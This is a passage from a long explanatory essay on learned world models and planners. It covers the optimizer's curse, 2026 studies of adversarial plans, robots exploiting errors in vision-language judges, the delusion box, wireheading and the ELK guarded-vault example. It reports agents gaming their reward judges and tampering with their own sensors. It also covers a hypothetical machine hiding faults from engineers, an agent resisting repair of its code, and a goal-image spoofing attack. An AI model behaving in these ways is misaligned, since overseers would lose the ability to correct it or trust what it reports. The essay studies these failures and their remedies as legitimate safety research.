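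LeWorldModel's training doesn't rule out such a swap. It rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state and spreads the states out in a cloud with the same shape in every direction. Let R be any rotation of the axes, or a swap of two of them. If the encoder outputs Rs instead of s, and the predictor changes to match, every prediction error keeps its length and the cloud keeps its shape. Both versions therefore score equally well in training, just as swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" made no difference to the rule for stopping. A sudden swap is unlikely in a network that continues learning from where it left off, but gradual drift is more plausible and could be harder to notice.

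Goals given as pictures still work after this change. When the system re-encodes the target picture with the updated network, the target rotates with all the other encoded states, so the distance ‖Rs − Rs*‖ equals ‖s − s*‖. But nobody can supply a single picture of everyone being free from distress, and the method fails if the network stops representing a detail the goal depends on.

Engineers could freeze the perception module as well, but the machine then couldn't form new concepts. If they instead refit the cost function after every update, it would no longer be fixed, and its meaning would depend on the examples they used.

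### Leventov's modifications

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the essay, thought engineers could repair the design. He saw immutability as a matter of degree. If the upper levels of the world model changed slowly enough, and only between versions of the machine, people could update the intrinsic cost and their tools for reading latent states to match. He suggested that these levels might need to stay nearly the same for five years at a time, so that the public could also get used to the machines. He also suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text.

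Slow learning would reduce the drift, but it conflicts with LeCun's aim of building systems that adapt quickly to new situations, which is part of how he defines intelligence. A planner can handle some new situations without learning, by using its existing model to search for new actions, but not those involving something the model can't represent.

Leventov's other main proposal is an "altruism controller", a module that records how much of a plan's score comes from social drives and how much from drives such as saving energy or gaining resources. He expects saving energy to dominate the score when a robot plans a hand movement, and people's happiness to dominate when it plans a day. If gaining resources suddenly dominated the score of a plan for the day, the controller would make the machine reconsider the plan. He acknowledges that the controller could fail, or that the machine could tamper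 with it.

It would help detect the behaviour in Byrnes's first objection, in which the machine seeks power to protect its battery. It would be less useful for the second, in which the machine plans to watch doctored films of happy people. That plan gets its good score from the social drives, so the controller would record it as unusually altruistic. The controller would catch the plan only if it recognised that the situation itself was abnormal.

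### Can engineers fix the faults as they appear?

LeCun regards safety as an engineering problem. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view that guardrails will make such systems safe by construction, and that careful engineering and regulation can control the risks as they do for aircraft. He blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

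This approach suits the objections that already apply to modest machines. A critic can learn the wrong cue in a simple game, a classifier can misread an unfamiliar face, and retraining can change the latent states that a warehouse robot's cost function takes as input. Comparing many plans is enough to make a planner favour such errors. Engineers can test for all of these faults before anyone gets hurt. The comparison with aircraft is still too generous, because an aircraft doesn't search for conditions in which its own safety systems give false readings.

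The plans to secure a power supply, drug people or stop them from switching off a film depend on a far more capable system, one that can predict how people will react to it and plan a long way ahead. A controller that only sets the valves in a chemical plant does not need to do either, so these objections hardly apply to the industrial products AMI Labs has in mind. They do apply to LeCun's long-term aim, since he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass humans.

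Whether iteration would work for such machines depends largely on whether weaker ones show the same faults first, which gradual progress makes more likely. But a machine that could predict how its engineers would respond to a fault might hide it because doing so lowered its predicted cost, and tests would then reveal less as machines became more capable. Byrnes adds that engineers may not be able to fix the faults they find, because nobody knows how to make a network robust against inputs chosen to mislead it.

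He therefore wants researchers to work out the intrinsic cost before they finish the rest of the design, and has invited LeCun to join in. By LeCun's estimate, there is time to try. LeCun said at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

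## What search does to the errors of a learned world model

When a planner uses a learned world model, some of the model's errors affect its choices more than others. Because the planner keeps the plan with the best predicted result, it may carry out a bad plan that an error makes look good, while an error that makes a bad plan look worse has no effect. In 2026, several research groups measured how much damage this does.

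### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects, and its errors average zero for each one. If it always chooses the project with the highest estimate, the chosen project will on average be worth less than estimated, because a project is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high.

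Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. Then

V_c − v_c ≥ V_c − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The error on the right averages zero, so the error on the left, which is the company's disappointment, must average at least zero.

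The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose every plan is worthless, with a true value of 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average score of the best of n such plans:

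(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The table adds one sound plan, worth 2, to the worthless ones and shows how often it loses.

| Worthless plans | Average score of the best one | Sound plan loses, if its own score is exact | Sound plan loses, if its score has the same kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% | 34% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost always | 88% |

The third column follows from the normal distribution. A single worthless plan scores below 2 with probability 0.977, so ten worthless plans all score below 2 with probability 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.79, and a hundred all do with probability 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10.

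Real planners often do better than this, because plans differ in value and the model's errors about them are not independent. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Large differences in value also make the planner more likely to choose the best plan. They reduce the average disappointment too, though by less than first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler corrected the average from 0.22 to 0.54 in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

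### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), Tian, Wen and Li looked for this effect in three released world models: DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM. All three use the simple form of LeCun's architecture, in which the goal is a picture and the planner scores each plan by its predicted distance from that goal.

People wrote the planner by hand. It uses a standard procedure called the cross-entropy method (CEM), which starts by sampling 300 action sequences. The world model predicts where each one would end, and the planner keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It then samples 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The plan is the average of the final distribution.

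In the Wall task, a simulated agent has to reach a goal by going through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues tested a planner on 148 of these problems, carrying out its current plan after every round of search. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, but on only 39% after 30, and on 28% when they extended the search to 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds, so plans scored better under the model even as they succeeded less often.

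Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. To measure how often a search ends in such a plan, they counted the problems that the planner solved in an earlier round but not in the last. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, some using MPPI, another widely used planner.

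| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% |
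| LeWorldModel | PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | CEM | 178 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom (going through a door) | CEM | 165 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze (finding a way through a maze) | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Some models are therefore accurate enough on their tasks to withstand search. But DINO-WM appears at both ends of the table, so a model's record on one task is a poor guide to how well it will withstand search on another.

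The researchers also measured how much of the ranking came from model error. They carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round of the Wall search and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs in round 10, but only 44% did in round 20. The early rounds probably eliminate the plainly bad plans and leave candidates of similar quality, so model error affects their ranking more.

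### Why the model's own scores missed the failures

Engineers might try to catch adversarial plans by using the model to score how good or how unusual each plan looks. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems the planner had already solved, where a later plan either still worked or had become adversarial. They measured how often each score ranked a random failing plan as more suspect than a random working one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

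The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance between the plan's predicted final state and the nearest training example did no better than guessing on either task. The best of several other measures of novelty reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube.

The search itself explains these results. The planner chose every plan for its low predicted cost, so working and failing plans alike had low predicted costs. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans also had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real camera frame would be. The model predicted an ordinary picture of the agent at its goal, with no sign that the actions would fail to get it there.

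The actions were slightly better clues on Wall, where some adversarial plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the normal range cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the share on Cube stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans on Cube mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

On Wall, the researchers traced the errors to faulty position labels in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the camera frames, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and as a result underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. Its average error on held-out data was normal, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The problem became apparent when the search chose actions that were too large.

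Retraining the model on corrected labels raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems to 5%. The planner and the goal pictures stayed the same, so the original fault was an error in the learned model. Like Uber's assumption that bicycles follow their lane, the error came from people, but it entered through the data, so no engineer could have found it by reading the code.

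### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues also found a fix that needs neither corrected labels nor a retrained world model. They trained a small second network to estimate the actions that led from one state to the next. During the search, this network estimates the actions from the states that the world model predicts. If its estimates differ from the actions in the plan, the planner penalizes the plan. The researchers call this a round-trip check.

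These world models predict one state for every five actions, so the check can recover only the sum of the five. An agent that moves right by 1 five times ends up in the same place as one that moves by 3, then by 2, and then stops. A check on the individual actions would penalise sound plans for details that the two states don't contain.

A simplified version of the Wall error shows how the check can work. Suppose a plan contains five actions that add up to 10. They would move the agent 20 units, but the world model predicts a move of 10. The second network has learned from real frames that a move of 10 units takes actions adding up to 5, so it infers a total of 5 from the predicted move. The plan's actions add up to 10, and the planner penalizes the plan for the mismatch.

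With the check, the final plan succeeded on 76% of the Wall problems instead of 39%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. MPPI's success rate on Wall with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94%. Planning took at most 3.1% longer on the timed tasks.

The check can miss some bad plans as long as it penalizes the adversarial plan by more than the model's error favors it. That isn't always possible. On Reacher, where the effect of five actions depends on more than their sum, success rose only from 37% to 41%. The check can also reduce success when the planner is already sound. On PushT with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52%, and Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to such planners.

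The second network is also a learned model, and the planner now searches for plans that score well on both models. With the check, success on Wall fell to 65% when the researchers doubled the search from 30 rounds to 60. They don't explain the decline, but one would expect it if a longer search also finds errors that the check misses.

### A goal picture that the model misread

In the Wall task, the planner found the model's errors by accident while searching for good plans, but an attacker can search for them deliberately. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this on LeWorldModel in PushT in *Spoofing the Latent State*. Changes to the goal image too small for people to see cut the planner's success rate from 87% to 32%, while random changes twice as large had almost no effect.

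The model's weights, the planner and the instruction to match the picture were unchanged, but the encoder now represented the picture as a scene with the block somewhere else, so the planner pushed the block towards that position. Altering the camera's view instead of the goal picture did about as much damage.

The fault counts as a false belief about what the user asked for, because giving the planner the correct encoding of the goal would have restored its behaviour. A household robot that matches "red cup" to a blue cup makes the same kind of error. An engineer who inspected the cost function would find the intended formula, the distance to the goal, even though the planner was competently pursuing a different goal.

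The random changes also show why average accuracy is a weak safeguard. The encoder would have seemed robust in a test with ordinary noise, because such noise is rarely harmful. A search by a planner or an attacker concentrates on the rare harmful cases.

### Robots trained against a judge

Training a robot by trial and error is also a kind of search. The robot tries many behaviours, and training strengthens those that score well. If people or a trained network do the scoring, training can strengthen behaviour that only looks successful.

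OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot, and an algorithm used their choices to learn a reward for training it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people saw the scene from a single angle and could not judge depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

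The people in that experiment could at least see the trick once someone pointed it out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) revisits the case and argues that such problems become more complex when another machine is the judge. Researchers now often use vision-language models as judges because these models can score a video against a written instruction, so nobody has to program a reward for each task.

General-purpose models have been unreliable at judging robots' performance. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained on such a model's scores for a nut-assembly task collected more and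 more reward without ever completing the task.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 40 robot tasks. The robots started with random movements, and their only reward came from the judge. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures with these two judges, the scores were high but true success was low, so the robots had learned to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

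A judge the researchers trained for the purpose reached the same standard on 24 tasks. When it failed, it usually recognised that the robot had not succeeded, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Its training included videos of clumsy and failed attempts. A version trained only on expert videos gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited its errors much more often. Schroeder and colleagues warn that robots can still exploit the better judge's errors in unfamiliar situations.

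### Opening the wrong drawer

A robot can also get better at both its task and exploiting errors in the model that scores it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a network built to score videos of robots. After training, the arm succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also failed by opening the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's own record of which drawer was open raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

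The researchers then ran the trained networks on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each version.

| Version | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| trained on Robometer's scores of re-rendered video | 18.3% | 10.8% |

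Developers usually check that a judge can distinguish success from failure and that the robot's success rate rises in training. Robometer passed both checks. In the simulation, it scored a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time. But in most failed runs the arm achieved very little, and these runs were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the successful run higher only 54% of the time.

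Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for cautious training, which rewards a high score r but penalises large changes in behaviour. The best solution multiplies the probability of each run by

e^(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the runs it competes with. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all runs together 0.32. Both outcomes were far above the average, so both grew at the expense of the runs that had achieved little.

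In a rough calculation where every run gets its group's average score and β is 0.5, success rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer failures could rise without Robometer scoring the wrong drawer above the right one.

Developers can apply the rule before training by running the original robot, labelling what it did and comparing the judge's average scores. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, although they made two of the predictions after training. In one study, a robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar one. The rule predicted trouble when the similar cube stood in a certain position, and training with the cube in that position raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

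The repair in the last row of the table uses the simulator to change the video that the judge scores. After each run, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video again and has Robometer score the new version. Before training, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19 on average under this method, below the average of 0.27 for all runs, so the rule no longer predicted that they would become more common. The method requires a simulator during training, but the trained robot can work without one.

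Unlike the planners, these robots stop using their judge once training ends. A planner uses its world model for every plan, so a correction to the model takes effect immediately. Correcting Robometer after training would not stop the arm from opening the wrong drawer, because training has already built the judge's error into the arm's behavior.

### Where replanning stops helping

A planner can limit the damage from a bad plan by carrying out only part of it, taking a new picture and planning again. Tian and colleagues found that this helped a lot on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second raised the total to 88%. The round-trip check hardly improved on that. On Cube, however, success was only 70% with replanning, and the check raised it to 81%.

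Replanning works if the first mistake is reversible and the new observation leads to a different plan. A robot that has dropped a glass can't recover by planning again. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) found that the second condition can fail too, in tasks where an agent pushes a block into position. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was. In most of these settings, the model kept predicting progress during the stalls.

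The planner in these tests started each search from what remained of its previous plan and improved it step by step, without any randomness. In a typical stall, the agent moved out and back without shifting the block, so the next picture was almost the same as the last and the planner produced almost the same plan again. The robot's own actions kept recreating the situation in which the model made its false prediction. The error lasted as long as it would have if the planner had aimed to preserve it, even though no plan scored better for doing so.

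Starting each search from a random plan breaks this loop. In tests with a T-shaped block, this raised the success rate from 53% to 66%. Giving the planner a memory of its recent prediction errors raised the rate to 69%, because a plan that had just failed to move the block no longer looked promising. Combining the memory with extra training on the planner's own earlier attempts raised it to 79%.

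Randomness alone did not prevent the stalls. CEM samples new plans every time, and the agent kept moving when it failed, but the block stayed in place in at least 90% of those failures on the three tasks the researchers examined. None of the remedies helped when the researchers coloured the block red. The encoder then lost much of the information about the block's angle from every picture, so taking another picture couldn't correct the model, and success stayed at around 11%.

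### Where uncertainty penalties stop helping

Another approach is to make the planner distrust scores that are likely to be wrong. Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgment made in advance about how good such options usually are. In a simple case where options average 0 with variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance σ², the corrected value is

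τ² / (τ² + σ²) × V.

With τ² = 1, a familiar plan that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 1.6 after the correction. A strange plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 is worth only 0.6, so the planner now chooses the familiar one. If both plans had the same error variance, the correction would lower both scores without changing their order. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, raised this point and asked where the prior should come from. A planner has the same difficulty, because the correction requires an estimate of how wrong its model is about each plan.

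Engineers often estimate this by training several models and penalising plans on which they disagree. When Tian and colleagues tried it on Wall with five predictors, success rose from 39% to 61%, less than the 76% they achieved with the round-trip check. Disagreement is a useful warning when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same faulty labels can agree on the same wrong answer.

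A larger search can also overcome a fixed penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the planner in the first table correctly estimates the uncertainty of each score, so it subtracts 1 from the score of every worthless plan and nothing from the sound plan, whose score is exact. A worthless plan now needs an error of more than 3 to win. The sound plan loses about 1% of the time against 10 worthless plans, 13% against 100, and 74% against 1,000. Engineers can increase the penalty as the search grows, but the planner will then also reject more good plans that are merely unfamiliar.

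## Diamonds, delusion boxes and a guarded vault: goals stated in learned concepts

A more accurate world model would have prevented most of the planning failures in Wall and similar tests. Several theorists have imagined machines whose models predict every sensor reading correctly. People still have to write a goal for these machines that refers to something in the world, such as a diamond. Some of the machines also have unlimited computing power, so any remaining failure must come from how the goal connects to the model.

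### A machine that makes diamonds

Suppose a machine's goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, which is a more exact definition than most goals have. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online guide to AI alignment, gives two reasons this definition may not be enough. Engineers might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they might know but be unable to find diamonds in the machine's model of the world.

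*Ontology identification*, a copy of which is on the forum LessWrong, works through the problem using a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sensor data, gives the most weight to short programs that fit the data, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. To make it produce diamonds, engineers would have to replace the reward with a count of the diamonds inside those programs. They know what the programs' outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the signal from AIXI's webcam. But even if a program contains a model of every atom in the room, nobody knows the model's format. If the engineers instead rewarded AIXI for webcam pictures of diamonds, it could build a device that took over the webcam and showed it such pictures.

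The engineers could also fix the model's format in advance. Suppose they know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They allow only models in which the world consists of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bound to. Carbon is type 6, so the goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

Real matter does not work like this, and quantum experiments will produce data that no ordinary atomic model fits. The simplest explanation the machine can consider is then a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This model predicts the data correctly, but the machine's goal now counts only the diamonds in the imagined world around the computer. Nobody can say what the machine would do to the real world while trying to increase them.

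Correct information can't fix this machine, because its models can't represent matter that isn't made of classical atoms. If the engineers allow richer models, it can learn the truth, but its goal still refers to type-6 objects, and the new model may not contain any. The common-sense fix is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. The LessWrong article calls the problem of redefining a goal to fit a new model the utility rebinding problem, and offers no general formula for solving it.

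Redefining the goal can also require a decision about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The original definition did not mention neutrons, so it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamonds count. The article compares this to deciding how much chimpanzees matter once people describe a person in terms of brain regions and mental abilities.

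A real machine would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds is enough to cause it. LeCun's fixed cost function has the same problem when training changes the latent states. One possible remedy is to restrict the machine to causal models, so that the goal can refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The machine could also ask its programmers, but this wouldn't work if its definition of a programmer also relied on the old model of atoms.

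### Carrying a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes one method for translating goals between models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

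The goal U gives each old state a score. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state s into probabilities for the old states z. The new goal is then

U₁(s) = Σ over z of φ(z | s) U(z).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ from old states to new ones, and makes each model imitate the other as closely as possible:

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

The first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of action x there, and translating that result back gives roughly what the new model predicts. A computer search adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

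In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. It also shows the new scores for this goal and for a second goal, which scores the old squares 0, 1, 2 and 3.

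| New square | Matching old square | Score if only the right end counts | Score if each step right counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as hoped. The other goal, which is not in the paper, changes more. Every step to the right used to add 1 point, but the steps into and out of the middle square now add only half a point each. An engineer might have preferred evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. How the corridor works doesn't determine which set of scores is right.

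The method also can't separate states that differ only in ways the agent can't detect. Suppose both models have one state with a real diamond on a shelf and another with a perfect fake. The camera shows the same picture in both states, and the agent can't change either state or find out which one it is in. The correct map meets all four conditions exactly, but so does a map that swaps the two states. A goal of having real diamonds could therefore become a goal of having fakes, just as a neurosymbolic network can swap "pedestrian" and "red light" without changing an answer.

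De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and the search sometimes settled on worse maps. He wanted to encourage others to work on the problem.

### The delusion box

Engineers could avoid translating the goal by defining it in terms of sensor readings, whose format stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent might manipulate the readings. Ring and Orseau examined which agents would do so in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011).

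They imagined a delusion box, which stands for any means an agent might have of altering its own inputs. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a program d for the box. If the world produces the reading o, the agent receives d(o). The box leaves readings unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

| Agent | What its goal rewards | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
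| Reinforcement-learning | a reward signal among its inputs | sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | readings that indicate success, the sooner the better | produces those readings |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next reading | makes the readings easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many theories of the world as possible | avoids using it constantly |

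Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

p > pr + (1 − p), or p > 1/(2 − r).

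If the agent can earn half the maximum reward honestly, it will use the box by the time p reaches 67%. If it can earn 90% of the maximum honestly, it will do so by the time p reaches 91%. Exploring can bring p close to 1, so only an agent that already earns the maximum has no reason to use the box.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty, because its reward halves with every step it takes. If faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes ten, faking is worth 2⁸ = 256 times as much. The agent will therefore use the box even if the chance that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 256.

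A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the world from readings it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal agent that already has the true model of its environment, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. Many of their arguments are informal.

The other three agents have the wrong goal by the test of correct information. The reinforcement-learning agent can have a perfect model of the world, including the box, and still set its reward to the maximum. Its engineers wrote the formula they intended, but the formula refers to a signal instead of what the signal was supposed to measure.

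Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The box already gives it the maximum reward, which it can lose only if something replaces the code it uses to operate the box. It would therefore try to stop engineers from repairing the fault.

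### Goals about the world instead of the readings

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its score from the model's state. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, and a false picture of them would make it harder to look after them, so he has a reason to avoid one.

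In his first formal example, the world has three on-off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores a point whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It can also overwrite its observations. The third variable always equals the previous value of one that the agent can observe, so an agent that has learned the rules and leaves its observations alone can match it every time. If it overwrites one observation, it has to rely on a rule that holds 99% of the time. If it keeps overwriting them, its success rate falls towards 50%. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

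Hibbard notes that this reason no longer applies in a completely predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model doesn't need further observations. He also offers examples rather than a general proof.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simple general result. (Wireheading is another name for this kind of self-deception, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.) They divide each state into w, the state of the world apart from any tampering with the agent's sensors, and d, the tampering. If the goal depends only on w, the value of an action a is

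V(a) = Σ over w of P(w | a) U(w).

Since d does not appear in the goal, the agent gains nothing from tampering. But the same paper shows that a goal defined over states can still reward tampering. If R(w) is the true reward, engineers could write the goal as U(w, d) = d(R(w)), which is the reward after tampering. This goal is also a function of the state, because the sensors are part of the world. An agent with this goal would tamper to set the reward to its maximum. To avoid that, engineers have to separate w from d inside a learned model, where nobody has labelled either.

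Hibbard's repair therefore depends on finding the right things in the learned model, which was also the diamond machine's problem. His goals start as descriptions to match against that model, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If nothing matches, the agent fails or goes on learning. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but he leaves the matching to other research.

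He adds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the model must be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Correct information would prevent that accident, but it might not help an agent whose description of John Smith matches someone else.

Engineers who can't write the goal down might let the agent learn it from a reward signal, but this gives the agent another way to cheat. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program can either lose or reach a neutral position. It assigns a two-thirds probability to a goal under which losing is worth −1 and a one-third probability to a goal under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the program loses and fakes a reward of 1, the evidence will favor the second goal. A program that evaluates actions by what it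 will believe afterwards therefore chooses to lose.

By its present beliefs, losing is worth

⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓,

so it should choose the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter's proposed agent makes this calculation, because it can choose only actions after which it expects the same evidence as it would from an honest signal. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward.

### The guarded vault

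*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor uses footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another network learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the network rates highest.

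Let v(a) be the predicted video for plan a, and J(v) its rating. The search maximises J(v(a)), so the diamond's actual location matters only if it affects the video. Suppose one plan keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. If both videos look the same, both plans get the same score. But if keeping the thief out works 95% of the time and the picture stays in place 99% of the time, the picture plan scores higher and the search chooses it. The optimizer's curse doesn't explain this choice, because the predictor is right about both videos.

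The picture fools people much as OpenAI's simulated robot did when it only seemed to grasp an object. More cameras would help protect the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a more capable system might find a way to fool every camera.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes looking inside the predictor to find out whether the diamond is still in the room. If the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with the camera, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering in some way. Engineers could add a reporter, a network that uses those calculations to answer such questions. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label correctly, and hope that it also answered correctly about harder ones.

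Training might produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers in the training scenes, because people judge those scenes correctly. When a plan fools people into believing the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

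Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator. If people label 100 out of 10,000 scenes wrongly, a perfect translator agrees with 99% of the labels and a perfect simulator with all of them. Full concept labels can rule out the reasoning shortcuts of neurosymbolic systems, but here people can't supply the most important labels, those for scenes in which the diamond is gone and everything looks normal.

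### Better labels and penalties

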